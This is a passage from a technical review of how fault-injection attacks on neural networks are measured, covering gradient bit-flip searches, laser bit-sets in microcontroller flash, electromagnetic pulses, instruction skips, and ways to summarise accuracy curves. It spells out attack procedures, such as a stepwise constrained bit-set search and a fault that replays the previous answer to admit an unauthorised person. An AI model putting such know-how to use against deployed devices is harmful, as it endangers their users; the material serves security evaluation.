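The loss may also be a poor indicator of how much accuracy falls here. Suppose a flip in the last layer causes 5 out of 100 images to be misclassified and adds 20 to the loss on each, while a flip in the first layer causes 30 to be misclassified and adds 2 to the loss on each. The average loss rises by 1.0 in the first case and by 0.6 in the second, so the search picks the last-layer flip, although it lowers accuracy by 5 points and the other would lower it by 30.

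Stutz and colleagues' joint search also did better when limited to the first convolutional layer, so greedy selection can't be the only reason wide searches miss these bits.

*BitHydra* (2025), an attack that makes language models more expensive to run, selects one bit at a time on the grounds that each flip changes the loss landscape for the next. The growing gradients in the convolutional layer support that premise. But the Bit-Flip Attack also recalculates after every flip, and it still needed over 50 more flips than the better attack.

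An evaluator who ran only the standard search on this network would have reported it as far more robust than it was. Repeating the search with new images might well not have exposed the error, because even 25 runs can give similar wrong results if they all concentrate on the last layer.

Restricting the attack to the first layer isn't always better. In the fully connected network without the convolutional layer, the restricted attack needed nearly 40 more flips than the full search to reach 50%. It makes sense to search the whole network and then each layer separately, which takes only a few extra runs when the network has few layers.

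### The recommendations, and what later studies do

Hector and colleagues recommend that evaluators set a fault budget, or at least report several graded targets. They also recommend using more than one trained network and attack set, publishing the training settings, inspecting the distributions of weights and gradients, and running localised attacks alongside the standard one.

Attacks are now fairly often limited to a fixed number of flips. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sets such a limit because flipping bits in real hardware is slow and expensive. Abumandour and colleagues still aim to reduce accuracy to random guessing, but allow at most 32 flips for image and speech networks. They run their own attack 1,000 times on each network and plot the share of runs that have succeeded after each number of flips. The plot shows directly how much the runs vary, and a run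 that never reaches the target counts as a failure instead of inflating the mean.

Their results also support the case for graded targets, because the strongest attack can depend on the target. In simulated memory with few flippable bits, their attack reached the random-guess level more often than three competing attacks in all 24 combinations of network and memory. When they counted a 10% relative loss of accuracy as success, DeepHammer outperformed their attack in four of the combinations and another competitor did so in one.

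The objective that the search maximises can matter even more than the images or the seed. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* tested three objectives on a robot-control network. The first measured how far the damaged network's actions moved from its original ones, and 1,000 flips did no visible harm. The second rewarded large actions and needed about 1,000 flips to reduce task success to zero. The third pushed the actions outside their normal range of patterns and needed only about 100 flips to do the same. The first objective is flawed because the distance from the original actions is at its minimum, zero, before any flip, so the gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction.

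*SBFA* (2025) similarly reports that the number of flips needed depends on the search method. On two 8-bit language models, a new search succeeded with one flip, whereas the gradient search of Rakin and colleagues usually needed more.

Five seeds and five attack sets are also too few to catch rare outcomes. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) includes 500 trials of random flips in the weights of a small 8-bit language model. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) were catastrophic. At that rate, five trials would miss every catastrophic case about 77% of the time, and 25 trials about 26% of the time. An evaluator would need 57 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

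The same arithmetic applies to training seeds that produce fragile networks. If one seed in five produces a network as weak as the outlier ResNet-20, an evaluator who trains five networks has about a one-in-three chance of training none that weak.

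## Laser faults on a microcontroller: a measured curve beside its simulation

A worst-case search returns a list of bits, but an attacker may not be able to change those bits in a real device. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues tested this on a microcontroller. They chose the bits with a search on a computer, injected the faults with a laser, and measured the accuracy. The measured accuracy curve was almost the same as the one predicted by simulation.

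Their search could choose only bits that the laser could change. The laser could only turn 0s into 1s, and it could reach only a quarter of the weights from any one position. Both limits come from the way a chip reads flash memory.

### Why a pulse makes a 0 read as 1

A flash cell is a transistor with an electrically isolated layer, the floating gate, that can hold charge. *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024) explains that the chip reads a cell by applying a fixed voltage to it and comparing the resulting current with a reference current. The chip reads a charged cell as 0 because it draws less current than the reference, and a discharged cell as 1 because it draws more.

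A laser pulse adds current in the silicon. The chip reads a memory cell as 1 when its current is above a reference and as 0 when it is below. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the reference is 10, a charged cell draws 4 and a discharged cell draws 16. A pulse that adds 8 raises the charged cell's current to 12, so the chip reads a 1 instead of a 0. The discharged cell's current rises to 24, which is still read as 1. Since the pulse only adds current, it can't turn a 1 into a 0. In their 2021 overview, Dumont and colleagues also tried and failed to force 1s to 0 on a chip of this kind.

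Colombier, Menu and colleagues (2018), in *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory*, found that the laser pulse causes faults while the chip fetches a value from flash, but leaves the stored value intact. The faults are transient because the pulse doesn't alter the charge in the cell.

Lasers can also cause persistent faults in flash. In *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers* (2023), Viera, Dutertre and colleagues permanently changed stored bits while the chip was reading them. Grandamme and colleagues did so on an unpowered chip by heating cells until they lost their charge. Neither study attacked a neural network.

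*Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* also reports the transient bit-set, in flash from two manufacturers and even with a laser spot far wider than a memory cell. But Grandamme and colleagues note that a manufacturer may use the opposite convention, in which a discharged cell stands for 0. The laser would then force bits to 0, and the vulnerable weights would be the small negative ones, so that −5 (11111011), for example, would become 123 (01111011). An evaluator therefore has to establish the fault model for each new chip before relying on a simulation.

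### Why one position reaches a quarter of the weights

The chip in the 2023 study reads flash in 32-bit words, each holding four 8-bit weights. The cells that store the same bit of different words share wiring, called a bit line. The laser's extra current enters the bit line, so it affects whichever word the chip is reading.

If the laser is over the bit line for the sign bit of the second weight in each word, it can set the sign bits of the 2nd, 6th and 10th weights, and so on. It can't affect any other bit of those weights, or any bit of the other three quarters of the weights. Dumont and colleagues kept the laser in one place during each run of the network.

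The larger network has 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits, so one position covers at most 155 bits. This reduces the search for five bits from about 25 million billion combinations to about 700 million at one position, or 22 billion over all 32 positions.

An earlier test on a single weight shows how precise the faults are. *Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model* (slides by Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) reports what the chip read when the laser was aimed at each bit of a weight of 32 (00100000). From the sign bit down, the values were −96, 96, 32, 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33, exactly as the bit-set model predicts. The third value is still 32 because that bit was already 1.

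### Hitting every weight within reach

Dumont and colleagues began without a search, firing the laser every time the program loaded a weight. They measured the accuracy and repeated this with the laser at different positions.

The smaller of the two main networks sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements of the petals and sepals. Its accuracy was 96% without faults and fell to around 30%, close to random guessing, when the laser covered a sign bit. At the most harmful position, the laser changed only five bits.

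(The 2023 paper gives this network four hidden neurons, but those would have only 16 input weights, and the researchers count 40 laser shots for the hidden layer. The figures fit the ten-neuron network in the 2022 slides, which has 40 weights, or 320 bits, in its first layer.)

On average, about 6 bits changed, far fewer than the number of pulses. Only 10 of the 40 weights lay within reach of any one laser position, and some of the targeted bits were already 1. A curve plotted against pulses would therefore make this network look several times as robust as one plotted against changed bits.

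A second laser spot could hit another bit line at the same time, so the laser could reach half of the weights. Up to 12 bits then changed, and faults below the sign bit did more damage than before. But according to the 2022 slides, accuracy didn't fall below 30%.

The larger network recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. It has a single hidden layer of 10 neurons and takes as input 50 numbers, to which Dumont and colleagues first compressed each image. It was 92% accurate without faults. Accuracy rose slightly at some laser positions. At the worst position, they report a "drop of accuracy (65.5%)" with 25 bit-sets.

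The figure could mean that accuracy fell by 65.5 percentage points, to about 26%, or that it fell to 65.5%. The first reading is much more likely. Dumont and colleagues measure the drop against the accuracy without faults, and their guided attack on the same network later reached 25%. They also used 100 test runs for each position, so the accuracy at a single position should be a whole percentage, which 65.5% is not. A drop of 65.5 points still fits if the clean accuracy was 91.5%, which rounds to 92%.

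Individual bits were harder to tell apart in the digit network than in the iris network. The flash layout may explain why. Grandamme and colleagues describe a chip with the same core and amount of flash, in which 2,048 columns of cells serve the 32 bits of a word, or 64 columns per bit. The first layer of the iris network fills only 10 words, which can occupy at most 10 of the 64 columns for each bit, whereas the digit network fills 155 words and may use all 64. If it does, the laser spot can overlap columns that belong to two different bits as it moves across the memory.

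### Letting a simulation choose the bits

Firing at every weight becomes impractical in deeper networks, and it also says little about how few faults an attacker needs. Dumont and colleagues therefore adapted the Bit-Flip Attack, the greedy gradient search, to the limits of their laser. They call the result the Bit-Set Constrained Attack. It works as follows:

1. Choose one laser position, meaning one of the four weights in each word and one of its eight bits.
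2. Rank the bits of the network by the gradient of the loss.
3. Discard every bit that is already 1 or that the laser can't reach from this position.
4. Set the best remaining bit to 1 and keep the change.
5. Repeat from step 2 until 20 bits have changed.
6. Do the same for the other 31 positions, and keep the damaged network with the lowest accuracy on the test set.

With m for the weight's place in the word and b for the bit, the last step selects

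W′ = arg min over m and b of Acc(W′(m, b))

where W′(m, b) is the set of weights after the search has finished at that position.

For example, suppose the laser is over a sign bit and the layer has a scale of 1/128. A bit-set then subtracts 128 steps, which lowers the real weight by 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the negative of the gradient. The table shows four weights that the laser can reach.

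| Stored weight | Gradient of the loss | Weight after a bit-set | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.9 | −116 | +0.9 |
| −7 | −1.4 | −7, no change | 0 |
| 30 | +0.6 | −98 | −0.6 |
| 45 | −0.2 | −83 | +0.2 |

The search would pick the weight of 12. The weight of −7 has the largest gradient, but its sign bit is already 1. Setting the sign bit of 30 would lower the loss. The only useful targets at this bit position are therefore positive weights whose reduction raises the loss.

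Dumont and colleagues set a budget of 20 faults to avoid the unstable random-guess target.

### The measured curve

In the simulation, the most damaging position was the sign bit of the second weight in each word. Dumont and colleagues aimed the laser there and fired it only when the program loaded one of the 20 selected weights. They also adjusted the laser to make the faults more reliable for weights stored far apart. Each accuracy is an average over 100 runs of the network.

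| Bit-sets | Share of the 4,960 bits | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.4% | about 25% |

The first five faults lowered accuracy by 53 percentage points, the next five lowered it by 14, and the last ten had no effect. Ten chosen bit-sets did about as much damage as the 25 at the worst position in the unguided test.

The curve levels off well above 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits. Dumont and colleagues attribute this to the most effective faults having already been injected by then. The laser's limits probably also contribute, since every fault in this attack makes a positive weight strongly negative, and the laser cannot reach three quarters of the weights.

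The output layer shows how such an attack can run out of useful targets. Each of its neurons produces the score for one digit. Suppose a fault makes one of the weights for the digit 7 so negative that the network never classifies an image as a 7 again. Another fault in the same neuron can lower that score further, but this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the network already misclassifies every 7. The loss on images of 7s still rises, so the search may keep choosing such bits.

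Like any curve from a search, this one gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. Using both laser spots might reduce it further, but Dumont and colleagues report the two-spot test only for the iris network.

The figures are also fairly imprecise because they come from 100 test images. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points for the accuracy of 39% and between 8 and 9 points for that of 25%. The fall in accuracy is far larger than this, but a difference of a few points between two such networks would mean little.

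### Why the simulation matched

Dumont and colleagues conclude that simulations can guide laser tests with high reliability. This means an evaluator can do most of the search on a computer and use the laser only to confirm the result.

A close match was likely because the simulation used the same fault model as the laser, including the limit to one position. The faults were also highly repeatable, so there was little random variation between runs.

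The network's structure also suits the simulation. In a fully connected layer, the program reads each weight once per image, so a transient fault during that read has the same effect as changing the stored weight, which is what the simulation does.

This isn't true of a convolutional layer, because it reuses each weight. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) describes a small CIFAR-10 classifier whose first layer uses each weight at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions. If the program reloads the weight every time, reproducing one simulated bit-set would take 1,024 pulses per image. To predict the effect of transient faults on such a network, an evaluator has to simulate each read separately.

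The measured faults did slightly more damage than the simulated ones. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the laser spot was wide enough to affect nearby memory cells. This is possible, but an extra bit-set in the same weight would usually make the fault milder, because every bit except the sign bit has a positive place value. In the 2022 slides, two simultaneous bit-sets turned a weight of 81 into 11110001, which is −15 as a signed integer, while setting the sign bit alone would have given −47. The difference may therefore have another cause.

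### What the evaluator had that an attacker might lack

Dumont and colleagues assumed an evaluator with complete knowledge of the network, including every weight, and full access to the device or identical copies. They had the program's source code and added code that signalled the laser when the program was about to load a weight.

An attacker who can't modify the code would have to find the right moment another way. Hector and colleagues, who used the same kind of signal, suggest working it out from physical measurements of the running chip, but leave this to future research. Persistent faults would avoid the problem. Grandamme and colleagues didn't need to synchronise their laser, because the chip was switched off.

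Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) also write in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that the need for an opened package and specialised laboratory equipment limits the use of lasers in real attacks.

These assumptions suit a worst-case security evaluation. CEA-Leti, the French research institute where much of this work took place, presents it as preparation for certification. Its *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* links the work to the European AI Act and argues that simulation makes evaluation easier. But a manufacturer can't use the measured curve to estimate how likely a product in the field is to be attacked.

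It is also unclear how far the result extends to other devices. The chip ran at 8 MHz, which is slow for a microcontroller that runs neural networks. Its 128 kB of flash could hold about 131,000 8-bit weights if it held nothing else, and the network had fewer than 0.5% of that number. Dumont and colleagues argue that the chip's complexity limits their method more than the network's does, because the evaluator first has to work out how the flash is organised. They propose testing faster cores such as the Cortex-M4 and M7.

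Simulated attacks have ruined much larger networks with around a dozen bit flips, but the simulated attacker could choose any bit and flip it in either direction. It is still unknown how many bit-sets from a single laser position would ruin a larger network on a real chip.

### Laser experiments on other networks and chips

Later laser research has done little to fill this gap. Hommes and colleagues' July 2026 overview of physical attacks lists only three studies that used lasers to alter weights as a microcontroller read them. All three used a Cortex-M3 and came from overlapping teams at CEA and Mines Saint-Étienne in France. An evaluator with a larger network or a different core therefore has to rely mainly on simulated curves.

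Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, did use a laser on a Cortex-M4, running a convolutional network of 70,914 parameters that classifies pictures of clothing, but they made the processor skip an instruction instead of changing a weight. Hitting a chosen loop iteration was very difficult, so they tested only one laser fault. It stopped the first layer after one of its 32 filters and reduced accuracy from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing. This confirms that a laser can disrupt a larger network, but the test gives only one data point, which is too few to plot accuracy against number of faults.

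The same bit-sets can also reveal weight values, because if forcing a bit to 1 changes the network's output, that bit must have been 0. Hector and colleagues used this to recover 90% of the most significant bits of the weights in the same small digit network on a Cortex-M3, with only 15 crafted inputs.

Other recent work studies laser faults on quite different hardware. *FaultyGarble*, by Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues, attacks a processor on a reconfigurable chip to extract weights from a network that runs on encrypted values. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) simulates faults in memristors, components that store a weight as an electrical resistance. In one simulation, a strong fault current changed the stored weight by raising a memristor's resistance from 138 to 336 ohms. A bit-set can't describe this fault because the weight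 isn't stored as bits.

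## Electromagnetic pulses and skipped instructions: faults that are hard to count

Dumont and colleagues could plot accuracy against the number of changed bits because each laser shot normally changed at most one bit, and they knew which one. Faults from electromagnetic pulses and skipped instructions are harder to count. One pulse may corrupt millions of bits, while a skipped instruction can make the network's output wrong without changing any stored bit.

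The count also depends on how the evaluator describes the fault. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) notes that the same physical event looks different at the level of transistors, instructions or software. An evaluator could record one disturbance as one pulse, three skipped instructions or forty wrong values, and all three counts would be correct.

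### One pulse on a memory chip

Breier and colleagues measured how many bits a single pulse corrupts. They stored four ImageNet classifiers in four number formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They aimed the pulses at a separate 4 MB SRAM chip without error correction. Most of the networks were too big for the chip, so they loaded the weights in 4 MB chunks. They fired one pulse at each chunk, read it back and put the damaged copy into an otherwise intact network. A graphics processor then ran the network on 4,096 pictures.

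This setup isolates the effect of wrong weights, because the pulse never reaches the processor that runs the network. It also excludes the crashes, skipped instructions and wrong activations that a pulse could cause on a complete device. Breier and colleagues leave tests on a running microcontroller to future work.

Each pulse corrupted 6% to 7.5% of the 33.6 million bits in a chunk, or 2 to 2.5 million bits, in every number format. One pulse on the first chunk of the 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy to 0.07%, about the same result that Rakin and colleagues got from 13 chosen bit flips. How effective the pulse looks therefore depends on what is counted, since it took one injected fault instead of 13 but produced more than 150,000 times as many wrong bits.

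The bit error rate can mislead too, because the wrong bits were clustered. About 15% of the bytes changed, with three or four wrong bits in each. If 7% of the bits had flipped independently, the share of bytes with at least one wrong bit would have been

1 − (1 − 0.07)^8 ≈ 44%

A simulation of random flips at the measured rate would therefore damage about three times as many 8-bit weights as the pulse did.

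The errors also followed a pattern of addresses that stayed the same after power cycles and over several days. Errors were much more common in the first 2 MB of the chip than in the rest. The damage to a layer therefore depends partly on where it is stored in memory.

### Which networks survived

The table gives accuracy after one pulse on a single chunk from the front, middle or back of a network. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

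| Network and format | Chunks | Clean accuracy | Front chunk hit | Middle chunk hit | Back chunk hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
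| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 8-bit VGG-11 keeps a Top-1 accuracy of around 70%, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 68.19%. (Top-1 accuracy, used throughout here, counts only the network's first choice.) The 70% seems to be rounded up generously from 68.14%, the accuracy after a pulse on a middle chunk, when the network classified two fewer of the 4,096 pictures correctly. That was the best case for this network, and a pulse on the first chunk reduced its accuracy to 0.15%.

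The 8-bit ResNet-18 has only three chunks, so its row covers every chunk the pulse could hit. Each of the three pulses reduced its accuracy to 6.4% or less, so storing the weights as 8-bit integers did not protect this network.

### Larger networks received a smaller dose

Breier and colleagues attribute VGG-11's resilience to the redundancy of a large network. But each pulse hit at most 4 MB of weights, whatever the size of the network. If an 8-bit network fills C chunks and a pulse corrupts 15% of the bytes in one of them, the share of all weights that change is about

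15% / C

This share is 5% for ResNet-18 and 0.5% for VGG-11, so it is about ten times higher for the smaller network. Breier and colleagues similarly calculate that one pulse changes only about 0.6% of the weights in VGG-11's largest layer. They still attribute the layer's robustness to redundancy, although the small share of changed weights might explain it just as well.

The results therefore don't show that a large network tolerates the same share of wrong weights better than a small one. A fair test would corrupt every chunk of both networks before measuring their accuracy. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small 8-bit networks lost up to 40% of their accuracy to pulses on non-volatile memory, and larger ones lost less. That result is open to the same doubt unless the pulses reached an equal share of each network.

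Size does help against a badly aimed pulse, which will probably miss the layers that matter most if the network occupies much more memory than one pulse can reach. If the 30 chunks between the first and last in the 8-bit VGG-11 all behaved like the middle one in the table, the average accuracy after one pulse on a random chunk would be 65.6%.

An attacker would aim for the first chunk, though. A network on a microcontroller also usually has far less than 4 MB of weights, so on this chip it would fit into one chunk and every pulse could reach its first layers. The results for the first chunk are therefore probably a better guide to small devices than the 68% figure.

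### Integers against floating point

A chunk holds about four million 8-bit weights but only one million 32-bit ones, so each pulse exposed a four times larger share of the 8-bit network. The 8-bit VGG-11 still did far better, which strengthens the case for integers over floating point. Exposing less than 1% of the 32-bit network was enough to ruin it, because about 1.3% of the weights in a chunk turned into "not a number", which spreads through every sum it enters. The comparison between 8-bit and 4-bit weights is less fair, since each pulse exposed twice as large a share of the 4-bit network.

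The chip's fault pattern may also have favoured the integer weights. Corrupted bytes often became 11111111 or 11111110. In the exponent of a floating-point weight, such a byte makes the weight enormous or not a number at all. In two's complement, the same bytes stand for −1 and −2, which are close to zero on a scale that runs to 127, although Breier and colleagues describe them as maximal values. If the networks stored their weights in two's complement, as the paper's description of the format suggests, the pulse effectively switched many weights off.

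A 4-bit network would lose more accuracy from the same bytes, because 11111110 holds two 4-bit weights, −1 and −2, which are large relative to the 4-bit maximum of 7. If pulses on another chip tended to produce 10000000 (−128), the 8-bit networks might lose much more accuracy than they did here.

### Skipping one instruction

*Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) cites experiments in which clock glitches, voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers made processors skip instructions. Such a skip would count as zero faults if accuracy were plotted against the number of corrupted weight bits.

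Gaine and colleagues studied single skips on a Cortex-M4, using the 8-bit clothing classifier described earlier. Besides the laser, they used electromagnetic pulses. Their test set had 100 images, on which the network was 77% accurate without faults. They targeted three parts of the program:

- **The first convolutional layer.** One skip ends the loop over the 32 filters early. Stopping after the first filter reduces the network to guessing, as in the laser test described earlier, but in simulations on five test sets, stopping at the 17th still left 75% to 82% accuracy.
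- **A bias.** The fault makes the program use a memory address in place of the bias of one neuron. An address is usually a far larger number, and accuracy fell to between 26% and 56%.
- **ReLU.** The fault stops the function from replacing a negative value with zero. Accuracy fell only to 74% with the laser, but to 61% with electromagnetic pulses, which also forced some positive values to zero.

Skipping one instruction therefore reduced accuracy by between almost zero and 67 percentage points. The table compares the methods for the bias faults, which hit one of the 24 neurons in the first fully connected layer.

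| Neuron with the wrong bias | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

The laser results match the simulation almost exactly, while the electromagnetic pulses did less damage. Gaine and colleagues report that the pulses produced a different wrong bias and were generally less repeatable. In the convolutional layer, some pulses had no effect, which raised the measured accuracy slightly above the simulated accuracy. Others crashed the board, causing sharp drops at two points on the curve.

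A measured accuracy per pulse is thus a mixture of outcomes. If a crash counts as a wrong answer, then

measured accuracy = p₀ × A(0) + p₁ × A(1)

where p₀ is the share of pulses with no effect, p₁ is the share that cause the intended skip, and the rest are crashes. Suppose a skip lowers accuracy from 77% to 30%, and that 20% of pulses do nothing, 70% cause the skip and 10% crash the board. The evaluator measures 36.4%, which could just as well come from a milder fault that works every time.

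The effect of a skip also depends on the software. Gaine and colleagues simulated a skip in the corresponding loop of CMSIS-NN, Arm's optimised library for neural networks, and the network labelled 98 of 100 images as T-shirts. They also simulated a fault that leaves out only one filter, which lowered accuracy by up to 20%, depending on the filter.

### A fault that repeats the previous answer

When the program exited the first layer early, at one of the first filters, the network produced the same output as for the previous image. This happened because the working memory still held that image's intermediate values, and the later layers processed them as if they were new. Gaine and colleagues call this a memory effect and warn that a device could accept an unauthorised person straight after an authorised one. The next normal run overwrites the old values, so the fault leaves no trace.

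Returning an old answer looks like random guessing on an accuracy curve, because with ten equally common classes in random order, the old answer is right about 10% of the time. But an attacker who controls which image comes first can choose the answer, which is much worse than a random error.

The order of the test images can hide a fault that makes the device repeat its previous answer. If an evaluator sorts the images by class and injects the fault on every second one, the previous image nearly always belongs to the same class, so repeating its answer would hardly lower accuracy. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the test set and check whether each wrong answer matches the answer for the preceding image.

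### Pulses, skips and neurons are different counts

*Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports that a single pulse can skip several instructions in a row. In *Multiple and Reproducible Fault Models on Micro-controller using Electromagnetic Fault Injection*, Khuat, Trabelsi and colleagues (2021) made a 32-bit microcontroller skip or repeat a whole block of instructions, with success rates of up to 100%.

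Other studies count disturbed neurons. *DeepLaser* used a laser to find which faults are possible in activation functions, then simulated them in larger floating-point networks. To change more than half of the answers, the attacker had to disturb at least half of the neurons in a layer that used sigmoid or tanh, and three quarters in a layer that used ReLU. As the layer grew from 15 to 80 neurons, a fixed number of faults did less damage and, as with the memory chunks, made up a smaller share of the total.

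A fault can also occur after the network has used its weights. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, changed the predicted class with a single clock glitch in the final step of a hardware accelerator. Hommes and colleagues use a fault as the secret trigger for misbehaviour planted in the network beforehand. An ordinary accuracy curve isn't designed to detect such misbehaviour.

### Pulses on a closed accelerator

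On some devices, the evaluator can't find out what a pulse corrupted. The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator, much more powerful than a microcontroller, with no published way to read its internal state. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired one pulse per trial, either while the stick was classifying 512 ImageNet pictures or shortly before it began. They sorted the trials into four outcomes:

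- **Unchanged:** accuracy stays within one percentage point of normal.
- **Small change:** accuracy moves by between 1 and 50 points.
- **Lasting collapse:** accuracy falls by more than 50 points and stays low until the user reloads the network.
- **Device failure:** the stick stops responding or returns an error.

The table gives the share of trials with each outcome, out of 256 trials per row.

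| Network | Time of pulse | Unchanged | Small change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During classification | 57.0% | 0.4% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Before classification | 68.4% | 0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50 | During classification | 47.7% | 2.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Before classification | 53.9% | 0% | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| VGG-11 | During classification | 25.0% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 40.2% |
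| VGG-11 | Before classification | 35.5% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 11.7% |

Between 18% and 31% of the pulses caused a lasting drop in accuracy to below 5%. The stick was also vulnerable while idle, so checking the network only when it loads isn't enough. The corruption could be in the weights, the compiled program or the accelerator's settings. Without knowing which, nobody can count the wrong bits or calculate a bit error rate.

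Identical pulses also did different kinds of damage. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 10 of them the network still gave varied answers but favoured a smaller set of classes, and in the other 12 it gave the same answer for every picture.

Leaving out trials in which the device failed can change the conclusion. Across all 256 trials, pulses during classification changed VGG-11's accuracy 35% of the time and earlier pulses 53%. Among only the trials that finished, the figures are 58% and 60%, which makes the timing seem not to matter. Kučerák and colleagues therefore report the failure rate alongside the rate of wrong answers.

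The success rate also depends on how well the evaluator has searched for a sensitive spot on the chip. The researchers ran these trials at a spot they had picked because it produced many wrong results and few failures. When they fired at 2,750 random positions before classification, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They also had only one stick, and another might respond differently.

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) has a similar problem with voltage glitches on programs that learn by trial and error. Glitches changed the action chosen by a small neural network in a small fraction of trials, without altering its stored weights. But the limits on the search for effective glitches differed between programs, so the paper draws no conclusion about which program is more robust.

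An "attempt" can also mean more than one pulse. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, an earlier study of the same stick, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues fired bursts of 50 pulses at a small digit classifier. Of 100 repetitions, 47% produced no successful fault, 32% caused a system error and 21% produced a wrong answer. If the pulses in a burst acted independently, 21% per burst would be about 0.5% per pulse. The 21% is not directly comparable with the 18% to 31% in the newer study, which used one pulse per trial and counted only lasting collapses.

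### Choosing the unit for the horizontal axis

No single unit suits all of these experiments. The table lists the main options.

| Unit | What it makes comparable | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses or attempts | The effort needed for different attacks on the same device | How much each pulse corrupts, and how long the search for a good spot took |
| Successful faults | The effect of the same kind of fault on different networks or programs | Failed attempts and crashes |
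| Corrupted bits | Physical attacks and simulations on the same network | The size of the network, and any fault in instructions |
| Bit error rate | Networks of different sizes under evenly spread faults | Clusters of wrong bits, and the layers they hit |

An evaluator who can read the memory back can convert pulses into wrong bits and error rates. If one pulse exposes M of a network's N bits and corrupts a share r of them, it produces r × M wrong bits and an error rate of r × M / N for the whole network. At r = 7%, one pulse gives a whole-network rate of about 0.2% on the 8-bit VGG-11 and more than 2% on ResNet-18, a difference readers can't see if a paper reports only the 7%.

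A success rate should be reported with its denominator. Hommes and colleagues divide successful faults by all attempts, including those that reset the device or do nothing. By that measure, Bhasin and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 21%. The same attack would have a rate of 31% if system errors were left out.

With a success rate p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

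1 − (1 − p)^n

If each burst has a 21% chance of success, at least one of ten bursts would succeed about 91% of the time. This assumes that the attacker can restart the device after a system error and that the device doesn't lock itself after several failures.

For instruction skips, it may be better to plot accuracy against where the skip occurs than against the number of faults. Gaine and colleagues injected one skip per run, so all their results would have the same number of faults. They plotted accuracy against the filter at which the loop stopped, which shows where in the layer a skip lowers accuracy most.

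## How to compare two curves

An evaluator choosing between two networks for the same job can compare their accuracy-versus-faults curves. If both curves come from the same test and one is higher at every number of faults, the choice is easy. Often, though, the curves cross, or one network leads clearly at ten faults but barely at three. The evaluator then has to decide which part of the curve matters. Reducing each curve to a single number involves the same decision, so readers of a paper that reports only that number can't make it themselves.

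### Four ways to summarise a curve

If A(k) is the accuracy after k faults, then accuracy at a fixed budget is A(S), where S is the number of faults the attacker can inject. This measure leaves out the accuracy at every other number of faults, so a network that collapsed at the first fault can get the same score as one that collapsed at the S-th.

The number of faults needed to reach a threshold T is

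K(T) = the smallest k for which A(k) ≤ T

Rakin and colleagues used K(T) in 2019, with a threshold of 11% accuracy for CIFAR-10. K(T) does not show the shape of the curve above the threshold. It is also undefined for runs in which accuracy never falls to the threshold, and leaving those runs out makes the network look weaker than it is. A mean does not show the easiest attack either, so it helps that *DeepNcode* reports the minimum and maximum number of flips as well as the average.

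Mean accuracy up to S is the area under the curve divided by S:

M(S) = (1/S) × Σ (A(k − 1) + A(k)) / 2, for k = 1 to S

Averaging accuracy over the whole curve makes one odd point matter less, but the mean doesn't show how many faults it takes for accuracy to drop. A network that stays at 90% for five faults and then drops to 10% has a mean of 54% over ten faults. Another that drops from 90% to 50% at the first fault and stays there has a mean of 52%. The means are almost equal, although only the first network still works properly after five faults.

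The last summary is the worst result over several attacks:

A_min(S) = the lowest A_a(k), over all attacks a and all k ≤ S

The lowest accuracy found at each number of faults comes closest to the true worst case, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the evaluator searched. Someone who runs ten searches on one network and only one on the other will probably find the first network weaker. Both networks should therefore be tested with the same attacks and the same amount of computation.

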